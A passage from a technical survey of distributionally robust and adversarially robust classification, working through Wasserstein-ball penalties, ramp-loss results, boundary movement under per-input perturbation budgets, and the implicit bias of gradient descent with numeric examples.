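$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big) + \rho K\lVert w\rVert_*.$$

Both papers prove this for the hinge and logistic losses without an intercept. The same argument holds with an intercept $b$. Moving an input does not change $b$, so $b$ is not penalised.

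The worst case in this proof is a dataset with nearly all the examples in place and a tiny amount of probability extremely far away. An adversary that had to move whole examples could be much weaker. Suppose ten examples all have $m=2$ under a one-dimensional score with $w=2$, and the radius is 0.05. A whole-example adversary can move one example by 0.5, which lowers its $m$ to 1 and leaves its hinge loss at zero. An adversary that splits mass can raise the average loss by nearly 0.1. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that for the hinge loss the two adversaries are equally strong if no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly.

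### Nine negatives and one positive

Put nine negative examples at $x=-1$ and one positive example at $x=+1$. With the hinge loss and $w\ge0$, the robust objective is

$$0.9\max(0,\,1-w+b) + 0.1\max(0,\,1-w-b) + \rho w.$$

ERM ($\rho=0$) does not determine a unique threshold, because any threshold strictly between $-1$ and $+1$ gives zero hinge loss if $w$ is large enough. A small positive radius selects the smallest weight that still gives zero loss, which is $w=1$ with $b=0$. The result is the max-margin classifier, with its threshold at 0, halfway between the classes.

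For any $w$ between 0 and 1, the best intercept is $b=w-1$. The negatives then have no loss, the positive has a loss of $2-2w$, and the objective becomes

$$0.2 + (\rho-0.2)\,w.$$

Below a radius of 0.2 this expression falls as $w$ grows, so the learner picks $w=1$ and the threshold stays at 0. Above 0.2 it rises with $w$, so the learner picks $w=0$ and $b=-1$. The score is then $-1$ everywhere, so the classifier labels every input negative and no longer has a decision boundary.

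The critical radius is $0.1\times2=0.2$, the Wasserstein distance needed to move the positive tenth of the data a distance of 2 onto the negatives. At this radius or above, the adversary can place both labels at the same input, where no score can achieve an average hinge loss below 0.2. The constant score $-1$ guarantees a loss of exactly 0.2 because it ignores the inputs. At a smaller radius $\rho$, the adversary can't merge the classes, and the threshold at 0 has a worst-case loss of only $\rho$.

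With the logistic loss the same data and the same adversary give a moving boundary. The optimal weights have a closed form here, and they give these thresholds:

| Radius | Threshold, hinge loss | Threshold, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2.69 |
| Above 0.20 | none (all negative) | none (all negative) |

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every example always influences the boundary, and the nine negatives together have more influence than the one positive. By a radius of 0.10 the boundary has reached the positive example, and from 0.18 onward the weight is zero. In both columns, a large enough radius makes the classifier misclassify the rare class.

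### Relabelling and bounded inputs

A finite $\kappa$ lets the adversary choose between moving an example and relabelling it. With the logistic loss, relabelling an example raises its loss by exactly $m$, since $\ln(1+e^{m})-\ln(1+e^{-m})=m$. Using the same $\kappa$ per unit of mass for movement would raise the loss by $\kappa\lVert w\rVert_*$. The adversary therefore relabels an example only when $m/\lVert w\rVert_*>\kappa$, which means that the example is correctly classified and lies more than $\kappa$ from the boundary. If there are no such examples, the norm penalty is still the exact worst case.

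In the nine-to-one example, a finite relabelling cost keeps the positive example on the correct side of the boundary. Let this cost be $\kappa=3$ per unit of mass and the radius be 0.3. The all-negative rule was safe only because the labels were fixed. The adversary can now relabel negatives, which raises the hinge loss of each from 0 to 2 and gains $2/3$ per unit of budget. Moving points gains $w$ per unit of budget. Reducing $w$ below $2/3$ therefore offers no further protection, because the adversary would relabel instead. The learner stops at $w=2/3$ and $b=-1/3$, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

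Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues think an infinite $\kappa$ is hard to justify in most applications, because it assumes that every recorded label is correct. Their general formula works for any $\kappa$ and still gives a convex problem, so it isn't much harder to solve.

Bounded inputs, such as pixel intensities, also weaken the adversary, because it can no longer move a small amount of probability mass arbitrarily far. The worst-case logistic loss is then strictly below the value given by the norm-penalty formula, because the logistic loss approaches its steepest slope only at infinity. For the hinge loss, the problem is still a convex program, but in general it is no longer ERM plus a norm. The nine-to-one result still holds if inputs must stay between $-1$ and $+1$, because moving the positive onto the negatives never leaves that range.

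### The 0-1 loss and the ramp loss

The derivation above doesn't cover the 0-1 loss, which is not Lipschitz because it jumps at the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) solve this case with labels fixed in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*.

Let $d_i$ be the distance from example $i$ to the boundary, counted as zero if the classifier already gets the example wrong. The adversary gains one unit of error for each unit of mass that it brings to the boundary, at a cost of $d_i$. Its best plan is to take the nearest correctly classified examples first and continue until the budget runs out. Linear-programming duality turns the result into

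$$\text{worst-case error} = \min_{t>0}\Big\{\rho t + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\,1-t d_i)\Big\},$$

where $1/t$ is the greatest distance at which an example is still worth moving.

For a linear classifier, $d_i=\max(0,m_i)/\lVert w\rVert_*$. Since rescaling $w$ and $b$ together leaves the boundary alone, the learner can choose the scale at which $\lVert w\rVert_*=t$. The problem then becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\;\rho\lVert w\rVert_* + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_{\mathrm{ramp}}(m_i), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{ramp}}(m)=\begin{cases}1 & m\le0\\ 1-m & 0<m<1\\ 0 & m\ge1.\end{cases}$$

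The penalty is the same as for the hinge loss, but the ramp loss stops rising at 1, so a stray point deep inside the other class adds no more loss than one just over the boundary.

In the nine-to-one example, the threshold stays at 0 for radii below 0.1. This limit is half the hinge figure because this adversary only needs to move the positive a distance of 1, to the boundary. Above 0.1, the all-negative rule does better because its error rate is fixed at 10%.

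On the 80/20 population from the earlier sections, where the lowest-error threshold is 0.693, the boundary does move before it disappears:

| Radius | Threshold | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 3.2% | 43.9% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 2.6% | 47.6% | 11.6% | 19.3% |
| 0.024 or more | none (always A) | 0% | 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

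The two classes are equally dense at 0.693, but class A's density rises quickly to the left of the threshold, while class B's rises slowly to the right. Within any short distance, the adversary can therefore push more of A than of B across the threshold. The learner responds by moving the threshold away from A until the adversary moves equal amounts of both classes. Robust training does push the boundary outward here, but only relative to A, the more common class. For class B, which already had the higher error rate, the robust rule is worse at every radius. Group DRO moved the threshold the opposite way, from 0.693 to 0.

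### Margins and the nearest fraction of the data

On a finite dataset with a small radius, the link to margins is exact. Let $e^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the family achieves on the training data, and let $\gamma^*$ be the largest margin among the classifiers that achieve it, ignoring the points they misclassify. With $N$ equally weighted examples and a radius below $\gamma^*/N$, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the lowest worst-case error is

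$$e^* + \frac{\rho}{\gamma^*},$$

and that the classifiers which attain it are precisely those with the fewest errors and, among them, the largest margin. The result doesn't require separable data or a linear model. It does require a very small radius, though. With 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.5, the radius must be below 0.0005.

At larger radii the adversary can bring more than one example to the boundary, and the single nearest point no longer decides the matter. The worst-case error is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

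$$\alpha\times(\text{average distance of the nearest fraction } \alpha \text{ of the data}) \ge \rho,$$

because the left side is the cost of bringing that whole fraction to the boundary. The average in brackets is a conditional value at risk, the quantity that appeared earlier as an average over the worst losses, applied here to the shortest distances. The optimal classifier maximises it, with $\alpha$ equal to its own worst-case error. At a radius of 0.02 in the table above, $\alpha$ is 19.3%, and that part of the population lies 0.10 from the boundary on average, counting the misclassified members as zero. So a robust boundary at these radii may pass quite close to a few examples if that keeps it away from many others.

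### Local minima of the ramp loss

The ramp loss is not convex, so training may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Integer programming can find the global optimum but scales poorly with the size of the training set. Ho-Nguyen and Wright tried ordinary gradient-based optimisation on a smoothed version with a squared-norm penalty, starting from 20 random points. Each example had ten inputs drawn uniformly from a box and was labelled by the sign of the first input. The runs ended in eight different solutions with 100 examples, two with 1,000, and one with 10,000 or 30,000. When they flipped 40% of the labels in sets of 10,000 examples, the average number of solutions was 3.9.

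They also varied the penalty by a factor of 10,000 on one dataset of 10,000 examples. The length of the weight vector fell from about 3.7 to 0.17, while the angle between the fitted and the true boundary grew from roughly 0.7 to 3 degrees. The penalty mainly changed the scale of the scores and rotated the boundary only slightly.

Their proof that no bad local minimum exists covers a much simpler case, with two inputs uniform on a square, labels again set by the sign of the first input, no intercept, and a squared-norm penalty. The only minimum in this case is $w=(w_1,0)$ with $w_1>0$. A stronger penalty makes $w_1$ smaller but leaves the boundary at exactly $x_1=0$, so the robust objective changes only the classifier's confidence in this symmetric population. They expect the result to hold with more inputs but have no proof, and the runs with small samples show that it can't hold for every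 dataset.

### Regularisation under another name

The surrogate-loss results arguably describe nothing new, since statisticians added norm penalties to ERM long before anyone derived them from an adversary. With Euclidean distance and the hinge loss, the robust classifier is a standard support vector machine. Support vector machines penalise the squared norm rather than the norm itself, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite an earlier result that for every radius some weight on the squared norm gives the same solution.

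One reply is that the transport cost determines which norm to use. Suppose the weights are $(3,4)$. If the cost is the Euclidean distance moved, the penalty is proportional to the Euclidean norm of the weights, 5. If the cost is the largest absolute change in any one input, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, 7. This is the Lasso penalty, which tends to set some weights to zero. If the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty is proportional to the largest absolute weight, 4. A practitioner can also make some inputs harder to move than others. With a cost of $10|v_1|+|v_2|$ for a change $v$, the penalty is proportional to $\max(|w_1|/10,\,|w_2|)$, so the first weight can be ten times as large as the second before it increases the penalty. This makes sense if the first input comes from a more reliable instrument. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) give a similar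 defence in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, that the cost function expresses the geometry of the data and the radius expresses the level of robustness.

The radius also lets us interpret the penalty weight as a distance in the units of the inputs, which suggests ways to set it. Blanchet and colleagues (2016) choose the smallest radius for which, with a stated confidence such as 95%, the ball contains some distribution whose best-fitting parameters are the true ones. For a fixed number of inputs, this radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Requiring the ball to contain the true distribution itself is a much stricter condition, and the usual bounds on the radius then shrink only like $N^{-1/d}$ with $d$ inputs. With 10,000 examples and ten inputs, the two rates are 0.01 and about 0.4, before constants.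 Blanchet and colleagues tested their rule on the square-root Lasso, a penalised regression method, where it performed about as well as cross-validation without the repeated fitting.

These replies explain where a penalty comes from and how large to make it, but they don't show that DRO finds boundaries that penalised ERM would miss. DRO can't do so for linear scores with fixed labels, unbounded inputs and a convex surrogate loss of the kind described above. In that setting, an experiment that compares DRO with unpenalised ERM may measure only the benefit of a norm penalty. The objection doesn't apply where the equivalence fails. In the nine-to-one example with $\kappa=3$ and a radius of 0.3, DRO puts the threshold at 0.5, whereas the hinge loss with a norm penalty gives either a threshold of 0 or no boundary, except for a tie at a penalty weight of exactly 0.2.

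### Nonlinear models

The upper-bound half of the derivation works for any model if $K\lVert w\rVert_*$ is replaced by the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the inputs. The lower-bound half can fail because it needs the loss to keep rising at that slope over a long distance. For example, if a neural network's score always lies between $-1$ and $+1$ and its steepest slope is 10, the bound at a radius of 0.5 allows the average hinge loss to rise by 5, but the hinge loss can never exceed 2.

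Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove only an upper bound for neural networks. With fixed labels, the bound's penalty is the radius times a product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. They use this product because computing a network's exact steepest slope is NP-hard even with two layers. Minimising the bound limits the damage the adversary can do, but it may select a different boundary from DRO itself.

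Chu and colleagues give more general conditions for an exact match, which don't presuppose a linear score. Roughly, the loss must not rise faster than some rate $S$ per unit of transport cost, and the adversary must be able to find destinations where it rises at nearly that rate. If the loss is the $r$-th power of a simpler function and the transport cost uses the $r$-th power of distance, the worst case is

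$$\Big(\big(\text{average loss}\big)^{1/r} + \rho S\Big)^r.$$

With $r=1$, this is the usual sum of average loss and penalty. With $r=2$, it adds the penalty to the square root of the average loss, as in the square-root Lasso. Earlier exact results needed stronger assumptions, such as a convex, piecewise linear loss.

Where no such formula applies, the practitioner can still use a dual form of the worst-case risk. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state it for a general transport cost $c$ and any loss that is bounded below:

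$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sup_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\lambda\, c(z_i,z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $z_i$ is a labelled training example, $z'$ is an altered version of it, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport. For a linear score and a norm transport cost, the inner maximum is infinite if $\lambda<K\lVert w\rVert_*$ and equals the original loss otherwise, so the formula reduces to the norm penalty. For a neural network, training must search for an altered version of each example that raises the loss. If the transport cost is zero up to a fixed distance and infinite beyond it, this is the same search as in adversarial training.

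Birrell and Shen prove that, with high probability, the lowest worst-case risk on a sample is close to that on the population. They focus on a small fixed radius, which suits protection against deliberate attacks. With a fixed radius, the difference between the DRO and ERM boundaries can persist however large the sample, as in the 80/20 population, whereas it fades if the radius shrinks as data accumulate.

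## Proofs about adversaries that shift every input by a fixed distance

An adversary with a separate limit on how far it can shift each input is much weaker than one limited only in its average shift, but it still moves the decision boundary. In the 80/20 population, it moves the threshold away from the common class A and into the rare class B, the opposite of what group DRO did. With two or more features, the boundary also tends to become shorter and smoother. How much ordinary accuracy falls depends on how much the classes overlap and how symmetric they are. It need not fall at all if the classes are far enough apart.

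### A limit on the greatest distance moved

Call the allowance $\varepsilon$ the budget. With the 0-1 loss, the adversarial error of a classifier is the share of examples that it gets wrong or would get wrong after some move of at most $\varepsilon$. This is the worst-case error over the limiting form of Wasserstein ball mentioned earlier, in which only the longest journey counts. Write $W_\infty(P,Q)$ for the longest journey that the best transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ requires, with labels fixed. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that, for a loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values,

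$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(g_\theta(x'),y)\Big] = \max_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(g_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Moving each input to the point within distance $\varepsilon$ where its loss is highest produces one of the distributions on the right. Every other distribution in that set also comes from moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$, so none has a higher expected loss.

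A plan that moves no input farther than $\varepsilon$ also moves inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, so the average-distance adversary of the previous section can do anything this one can. It can also do much more damage. At a radius of 0.02, it moved the best threshold in the 80/20 population from 0.693 to 0.94 and raised the worst-case error to 19.3%. With a limit of 0.02 on each input, the best threshold is 0.707 and the worst-case error is 11.5%.

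### The condition at a boundary point

Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by that class's share of the population. If the classifier predicts A below a threshold $t$ and B above it, the adversary can make it misclassify every member of A above $t-\varepsilon$ and every member of B below $t+\varepsilon$.

Raising the threshold by a tiny amount $h$ rescues about $p_A(t-\varepsilon)\,h$ of class A and exposes about $p_B(t+\varepsilon)\,h$ of class B. At the best threshold, neither a small rise nor a small fall can help, so the two amounts must be equal:

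$$p_A(t-\varepsilon) = p_B(t+\varepsilon).$$

García Trillos and Murray (2020) derive this condition in *Adversarial Classification* for every boundary point of a one-dimensional classifier. With no budget, it reduces to $p_A(t)=p_B(t)$, the condition for the Bayes classifier. With a positive budget, it depends on the density of A one budget to the left of the boundary and the density of B one budget to the right, rather than on the densities at the boundary itself.

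### The 80/20 population

In the running example, the condition is

$$0.8\,e^{-(t-\varepsilon+1)^2/2} = 0.2\,e^{-(t+\varepsilon-1)^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $2t(1-\varepsilon)=\ln 4$, so for budgets below 1

$$t = \frac{\ln 4}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Threshold | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
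| 0.25 | 0.924 | 2.7% | 47.0% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.9% | 65.0% | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.773 | under 0.1% | 96.2% | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| 1 or more | none (always A) | 0% | 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

"Outward" here means away from the majority class and into the minority class. At a budget of 0.5, the classifier misses nearly two thirds of class B. It uses the threshold that the Bayes classifier would use if A were sixteen times as common as B, rather than four times. If the classes were equal in size, the threshold would stay at 0 for every budget below 1.

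At a budget of 0.5, moving the threshold from 0.693 to its new value reduces the adversarial error from 20.8% to 18.6%. The error at the old threshold is higher than that of always predicting A.

A small budget barely changes the overall error, so anyone who tracks only overall accuracy could miss the shift in the threshold. The two densities are equal at the Bayes threshold, so a small shift adds almost exactly as much error on class B as it removes on class A. A budget of 0.1 adds about 0.04 percentage points to the overall error but 3 points to the error on class B.

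The threshold formula gives the best classifier of any kind, including rules that cut the line into many pieces. If the adversary ignores the classifier and always moves A right by $\varepsilon$ and B left by $\varepsilon$, the two classes have normal distributions with means $-(1-\varepsilon)$ and $1-\varepsilon$. No classifier has a lower error on this shifted population than its Bayes classifier, which has exactly this threshold. The fixed shift is also the adversary's best reply to this threshold, so no classifier can have a lower adversarial error.

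At a budget of 1, the plan shifts both classes so that they coincide at 0. Four fifths of the examples at every input then belong to A, so the learner can do no better than predict A everywhere.

Adversarial training with the logistic loss and a linear score gives the same result. If the weight is positive, the worst shift for each example is again to the right for A and to the left for B, so training amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the shifted population. In that population, the log-odds of B are $2(1-\varepsilon)x-\ln 4$. At a budget of 0.5, the fitted score is $x-1.386$, which has half the slope of the ERM score and a different zero. The Kullback-Leibler adversary also halved the slope, at a temperature of 1, but did not move the zero.

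*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves the general version for two spherical normal classes with any number of inputs and moves measured by Euclidean distance, and plots this same case of a 20% minority and a budget of 0.5. If the class means are $\pm\mu$ and the variance is 1, the best robust boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to $\mu$, at a distance

$$\frac{\ln(\text{majority share}/\text{minority share})}{2(\lVert\mu\rVert-\varepsilon)}$$

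from the midpoint, on the minority's side. The paper also shows that for any classifier there is a linear one that does at least as well on both ordinary and adversarial error. More data or a deeper network therefore can't remove the trade-off in this population.

### How the boundary moves as the budget grows

García Trillos and Murray's main idea is to treat the budget like time and follow the boundary as it grows, starting from the Bayes classifier. Differentiating the boundary condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives

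$$p_A'(t-\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{dt}{d\varepsilon}-1\Big) = p_B'(t+\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{dt}{d\varepsilon}+1\Big),$$

and solving for the speed gives

$$\frac{dt}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{p_A'(t-\varepsilon)+p_B'(t+\varepsilon)}{p_A'(t-\varepsilon)-p_B'(t+\varepsilon)}.$$

When B lies to the left of the boundary point, the equation is the mirror image. Each boundary point follows its own equation, so a standard numerical solver can trace them all without optimisation.

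In the running example the right-hand side simplifies to $t/(1-\varepsilon)$. Starting from $t=\ln(4)/2$, the solution is the threshold formula above.

At a budget of zero, the numerator is the slope of the total density $p=p_A+p_B$. The denominator is negative because $p_B$ overtakes $p_A$ as $x$ increases. The boundary therefore starts to move towards lower total density, where the adversary has fewer examples to push across it.

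Class imbalance is therefore only one possible cause of boundary movement. García Trillos and Murray give an example with two classes of equal size, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier assigns the narrow class the interval from $-2.57$ to $1.24$. Both ends lie on slopes of the total density, so both move outward, away from the narrow class and into the spread-out one. Solving the boundary condition at a budget of 0.25 puts them at $-3.23$ and $1.44$.

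The boundary condition is only a necessary one. It rules out improvement by small shifts, and a completely different classifier might still be better. García Trillos and Murray prove that the differential equation gives the global optimum for all budgets up to some positive limit if three things hold:

- both class densities have continuous slopes;
- $p_A$ and $p_B$ cross at finitely many points where they are positive;
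- their slopes differ at each of those crossings.

The proof matches examples from opposite classes. If a member of A and a member of B are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint between them, where every classifier misclassifies one of them. The lowest possible adversarial error equals the largest share of the population that belongs to B and can be matched in this way with an equal amount of A. Earlier work proved this for classes of equal size, and García Trillos and Murray extend it to unequal ones. They then construct a matching whose size equals the adversarial error of the boundary that the equation traces, which shows that no classifier can have a lower adversarial error.

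The theorem gives no value for the limit on the budget, and above that limit the optimal classifier may change shape abruptly. Suppose the Bayes classifier predicts B on a short interval and A on both sides of it. Once the interval is narrower than $2\varepsilon$, the adversary can push any member of B out of it, so the interval prevents no errors on B and only lets the adversary cause errors on nearby members of A by pushing them in. The optimal classifier must have dropped the interval by then. *Provable tradeoffs* finds similar jumps with three normally distributed classes in a row. When the classes have shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, the Bayes classifier predicts the middle class on an interval, but a classifier that never predicts it can have a lower adversarial error.

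These results assume that the population distribution is known. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study classifiers fitted to samples in a closely related model, where each of the adversary's moves has a transport cost and the learner may choose labels at random. For two classes that each have a density and a connected range of inputs, they prove that the robust classifier is unique. They also prove that robust classifiers fitted to samples converge to the population's robust classifier as the samples grow. Their argument uses the regularity of the cost function, so the uniqueness result may not carry over to a fixed budget, where the cost jumps from zero to infinity once a move exceeds the budget.

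### Density and curvature in higher dimensions

With two or more inputs the boundary is a curve or a surface, and its shape matters as well as its position. Let $\nu$ be the unit vector that points straight out of the region where the classifier predicts B. García Trillos and Murray show that, as the budget starts to grow from zero, each point of a smooth Bayes boundary moves in the direction of $\nu$ at the speed

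$$v = -\,\frac{\nabla p\cdot\nu \;+\; p\sum_i\kappa_i}{(\nabla p_A-\nabla p_B)\cdot\nu}.$$

The term $\nabla p\cdot\nu$ is the slope of the total density in the outward direction. If examples are denser just outside the region than just inside, the slope is positive and the boundary moves inward, toward lower density, as in the one-dimensional case.

The $\kappa_i$ are the principal curvatures, which measure how sharply the boundary bends in each direction. They are positive where the region bulges outward, and a disc of radius $r$ has only one, $1/r$. The minus sign in front makes bulges shrink and dents fill in. Bulges shrink because a thin strip just outside a bulge covers more area than an equally thin strip just inside it, so the adversary can push more examples into the region than out of it.

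The denominator is the rate at which A overtakes B as one moves outward, and it is positive at an ordinary Bayes boundary. Where A overtakes B gradually, the denominator is small and the boundary moves fast, because examples near the boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class and reassigning them reduces accuracy only slightly.

García Trillos and Murray isolate the effect of curvature with examples spread evenly over a ball. In the two-dimensional version, a fraction $s$ of the examples at distance $s$ from the centre of a unit disc belong to A, and the rest belong to B. The Bayes classifier predicts B inside a radius of 0.5. The density is flat, the curvature is 2 and the denominator is twice the total density, so the speed is $-1$ and the radius initially shrinks at the same rate as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.05, the radius that satisfies the boundary condition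 is 0.437.

The same example shows how tracking can fail. The boundary condition has a solution for budgets up to about 0.104, but from about 0.089, when the radius is still 0.35, always predicting A has a lower adversarial error than the disc. The optimum must therefore jump at or before a budget of about 0.089, and this jump cannot be predicted from the circle's movement.

The guarantee of a global optimum is also weaker in higher dimensions, because it assumes that the evolution equation has a smooth solution. García Trillos and Murray expect this for small budgets but do not prove it.

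### Adversarial error as a penalty on perimeter

There is a simpler way to see why short boundaries help. Every adversarial error is either an ordinary error or a correctly classified example that lies within reach of the boundary. For any classifier, therefore,

$$\text{adversarial error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{share of correct examples within } \varepsilon \text{ of the boundary}.$$

In the running example with a budget of 0.5, the two terms are 11.2% and 9.6% at the Bayes threshold and 13.7% and 4.9% at the robust threshold.

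Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, divide the last term by $\varepsilon$ and show that the result behaves like a perimeter. For a small budget and smooth densities, the last term, which measures the strip around the boundary, is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the boundary's length, with each piece of length weighted by the total density there. Adversarial training is then close to ERM with a penalty on long boundaries through regions of high density. If the penalty is the strip term itself instead of this approximation, the equivalence is exact at every budget, for any measure of distance, and for both finite samples and populations. This penalty applies to the shape of the region and doesn't require a score, whereas the Wasserstein adversary of the previous section led to a penalty on the weights of a linear score.

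Bungert and colleagues use the equivalence to prove that, with Euclidean distance and any positive budget, at least one optimal classifier has a boundary with no corners, meaning that its direction changes continuously along its length. Bayes boundaries can have corners. Suppose the positive examples come from round normal clouds centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the negative ones from clouds at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and all four are equally common. The Bayes boundary then consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. For any positive adversarial budget, at least one optimal classifier has a boundary without such a crossing.

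The learner in this theorem can choose any region. The theorem shows that a smooth optimum exists, but not that a particular network will find it.

Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, follow the boundary for longer. Mean curvature flow is the process by which a curve or surface moves at a speed proportional to its own curvature. It rounds off a wobbly loop and then shrinks it. They prove that a boundary follows a density-weighted version of this flow, but for a modified training scheme:

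1. The learner starts from the Bayes classifier.
2. At each step it chooses a new classifier that has a small perimeter penalty and agrees with the previous one. Disagreement costs more the farther an example lies from the previous boundary.
3. The budget per step shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion.

In the limit, the outward speed has the same numerator as in García Trillos and Murray's formula, but the denominator is the total density $p$. The speed no longer depends on how gradually one class gives way to the other across the boundary, because after the first step each new classifier is compared with the previous one instead of the labels. The proof assumes a smooth Bayes boundary and holds until the flow first breaks down, for instance when a region splits in two or vanishes.

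Without the distance weighting, the scheme would never move from a smooth starting boundary once the budget was small enough. The theorem therefore supports the idea that adversarial training works partly by shortening the boundary, but it does not cover adversarial training as practitioners run it. Whether the boundaries of trained networks also flatten would have to be measured.

### Imbalance, symmetry and the choice of distance

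When the classes are spherical and of equal size and distance is Euclidean, ordinary and adversarial accuracy do not trade off, even though the classes overlap. The adversary's best strategy is to move the two means closer together along the line between them, and by symmetry this leaves the boundary where it was.

Measuring distance by the largest change in any one input breaks this symmetry. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and are independent within each class, with class means $\pm(2,\,0.5)$. A budget of 0.3 lets the adversary move each mean 0.3 closer to zero in both inputs, to $\pm(1.7,\,0.2)$. The second input loses a much larger fraction of its signal than the first, so the robust classifier relies on it less, and the boundary rotates by about 7 degrees. The ordinary error rises only from 1.96% to 2.04%. At a budget of 0.5, the second input has no signal left, so the robust classifier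 ignores it and the ordinary error is 2.28%.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* derives when such a rotation occurs for normal classes of equal size. If the inputs are independent within each class, the robust and Bayes boundaries coincide only if the means of all inputs that carry signal have the same size, and that size is at least the budget. Real data would rarely satisfy this condition. But for small budgets, the extra ordinary error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and it shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. Doubling the means in the example to $\pm(4,\,1)$ reduces the effect of a 0.3 budget to less than one extra error in a million.

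Class imbalance normally makes classification easier, because guessing the more common class is right more often. The same paper proves that a slight imbalance can instead increase the robust classifier's ordinary error. In one dimension, this happens once the budget exceeds half the distance from a class mean to the midpoint. With means at $\pm1$ and a budget of 0.6, changing the class shares from 50/50 to 70/30 lowers the Bayes classifier's error from 15.9% to 13.9% but raises the robust classifier's from 15.9% to 17.1%. The imbalance moves the robust threshold so far toward the minority class that the added errors on that class outweigh the reduction in errors on the majority.

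### Classes with a gap between them

These drawbacks all arise in populations whose classes overlap. If every member of A is more than $2\varepsilon$ from every member of B, the learner can assign each input to the class of the nearest possible example. Moving an example by $\varepsilon$ or less then leaves its prediction correct, so ordinary and adversarial error are both zero.

Suppose A is spread evenly between $-2$ and $-1$, and B between 1 and 2, with shares of 80% and 20% as before. Every threshold between $-1$ and 1 has an ordinary error of zero, so ERM with the 0-1 loss does not distinguish between them. With a budget of 0.5, robust training rules out thresholds within 0.5 of either class, leaving those from $-0.5$ to 0.5. With a budget of 1, only the max-margin threshold, 0, remains. In this example, robust training moves the boundary away from both classes, and the class shares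 do not affect the result.

They regain it as soon as the budget exceeds half the gap. At a budget of 1.1, the best threshold is 0.1, which still gives zero ordinary error. The adversary can't move any of A across this threshold, but it can move the nearest fifth of B across.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters* reports a 2020 finding by Yang and colleagues that the classes in benchmark image datasets are far enough apart for a single classifier to be optimal for both ordinary and adversarial accuracy. If so, the usual loss of accuracy after adversarial training on those datasets must come from something other than the population, such as too few examples, a limited family of models or the training method. However, the gap between classes in a finite set of images can narrow but not widen as more images are added, so finding a gap in a dataset doesn't prove that the classes are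 separated in the population.

The opposite conclusion, that the trade-off is unavoidable, depends on the normal distributions used in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. Their tails always overlap, and the paper points out that cutting them off to create a gap would cause a large error. In the 80/20 population, creating a gap of 1, enough for a budget of 0.5, would require discarding at least 18.6% of the population. This minimum equals the lowest adversarial error at that budget because both are the share of examples that prevent a clean separation.

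## Proofs about models trained until they fit every example

When a model can fit every training example, the training objective no longer determines the decision boundary. If one straight line separates two classes, many others usually do too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that scaling up any separating score drives the logistic loss on every example towards zero without changing the classifier. Every separating line can therefore bring both the ERM and reweighting DRO losses arbitrarily close to zero.

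The training algorithm then determines which solution training reaches. Researchers call its tendency to reach a particular solution its implicit bias. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, is biased towards the max-margin classifier. For linear models, the proofs show that reweighting the examples does not change this endpoint, although training may take extremely long to reach it.

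### The limit of gradient descent

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study a linear score $w\cdot x$ without an intercept, trained on linearly separable data with the logistic loss or another smooth loss with an exponential tail. They prove that from any starting point, with a small enough fixed step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

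$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

The vector $\hat w$ defines the max-margin classifier. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$, so the direction of $w(t)$ converges to that of $\hat w$ even though its length grows without bound.

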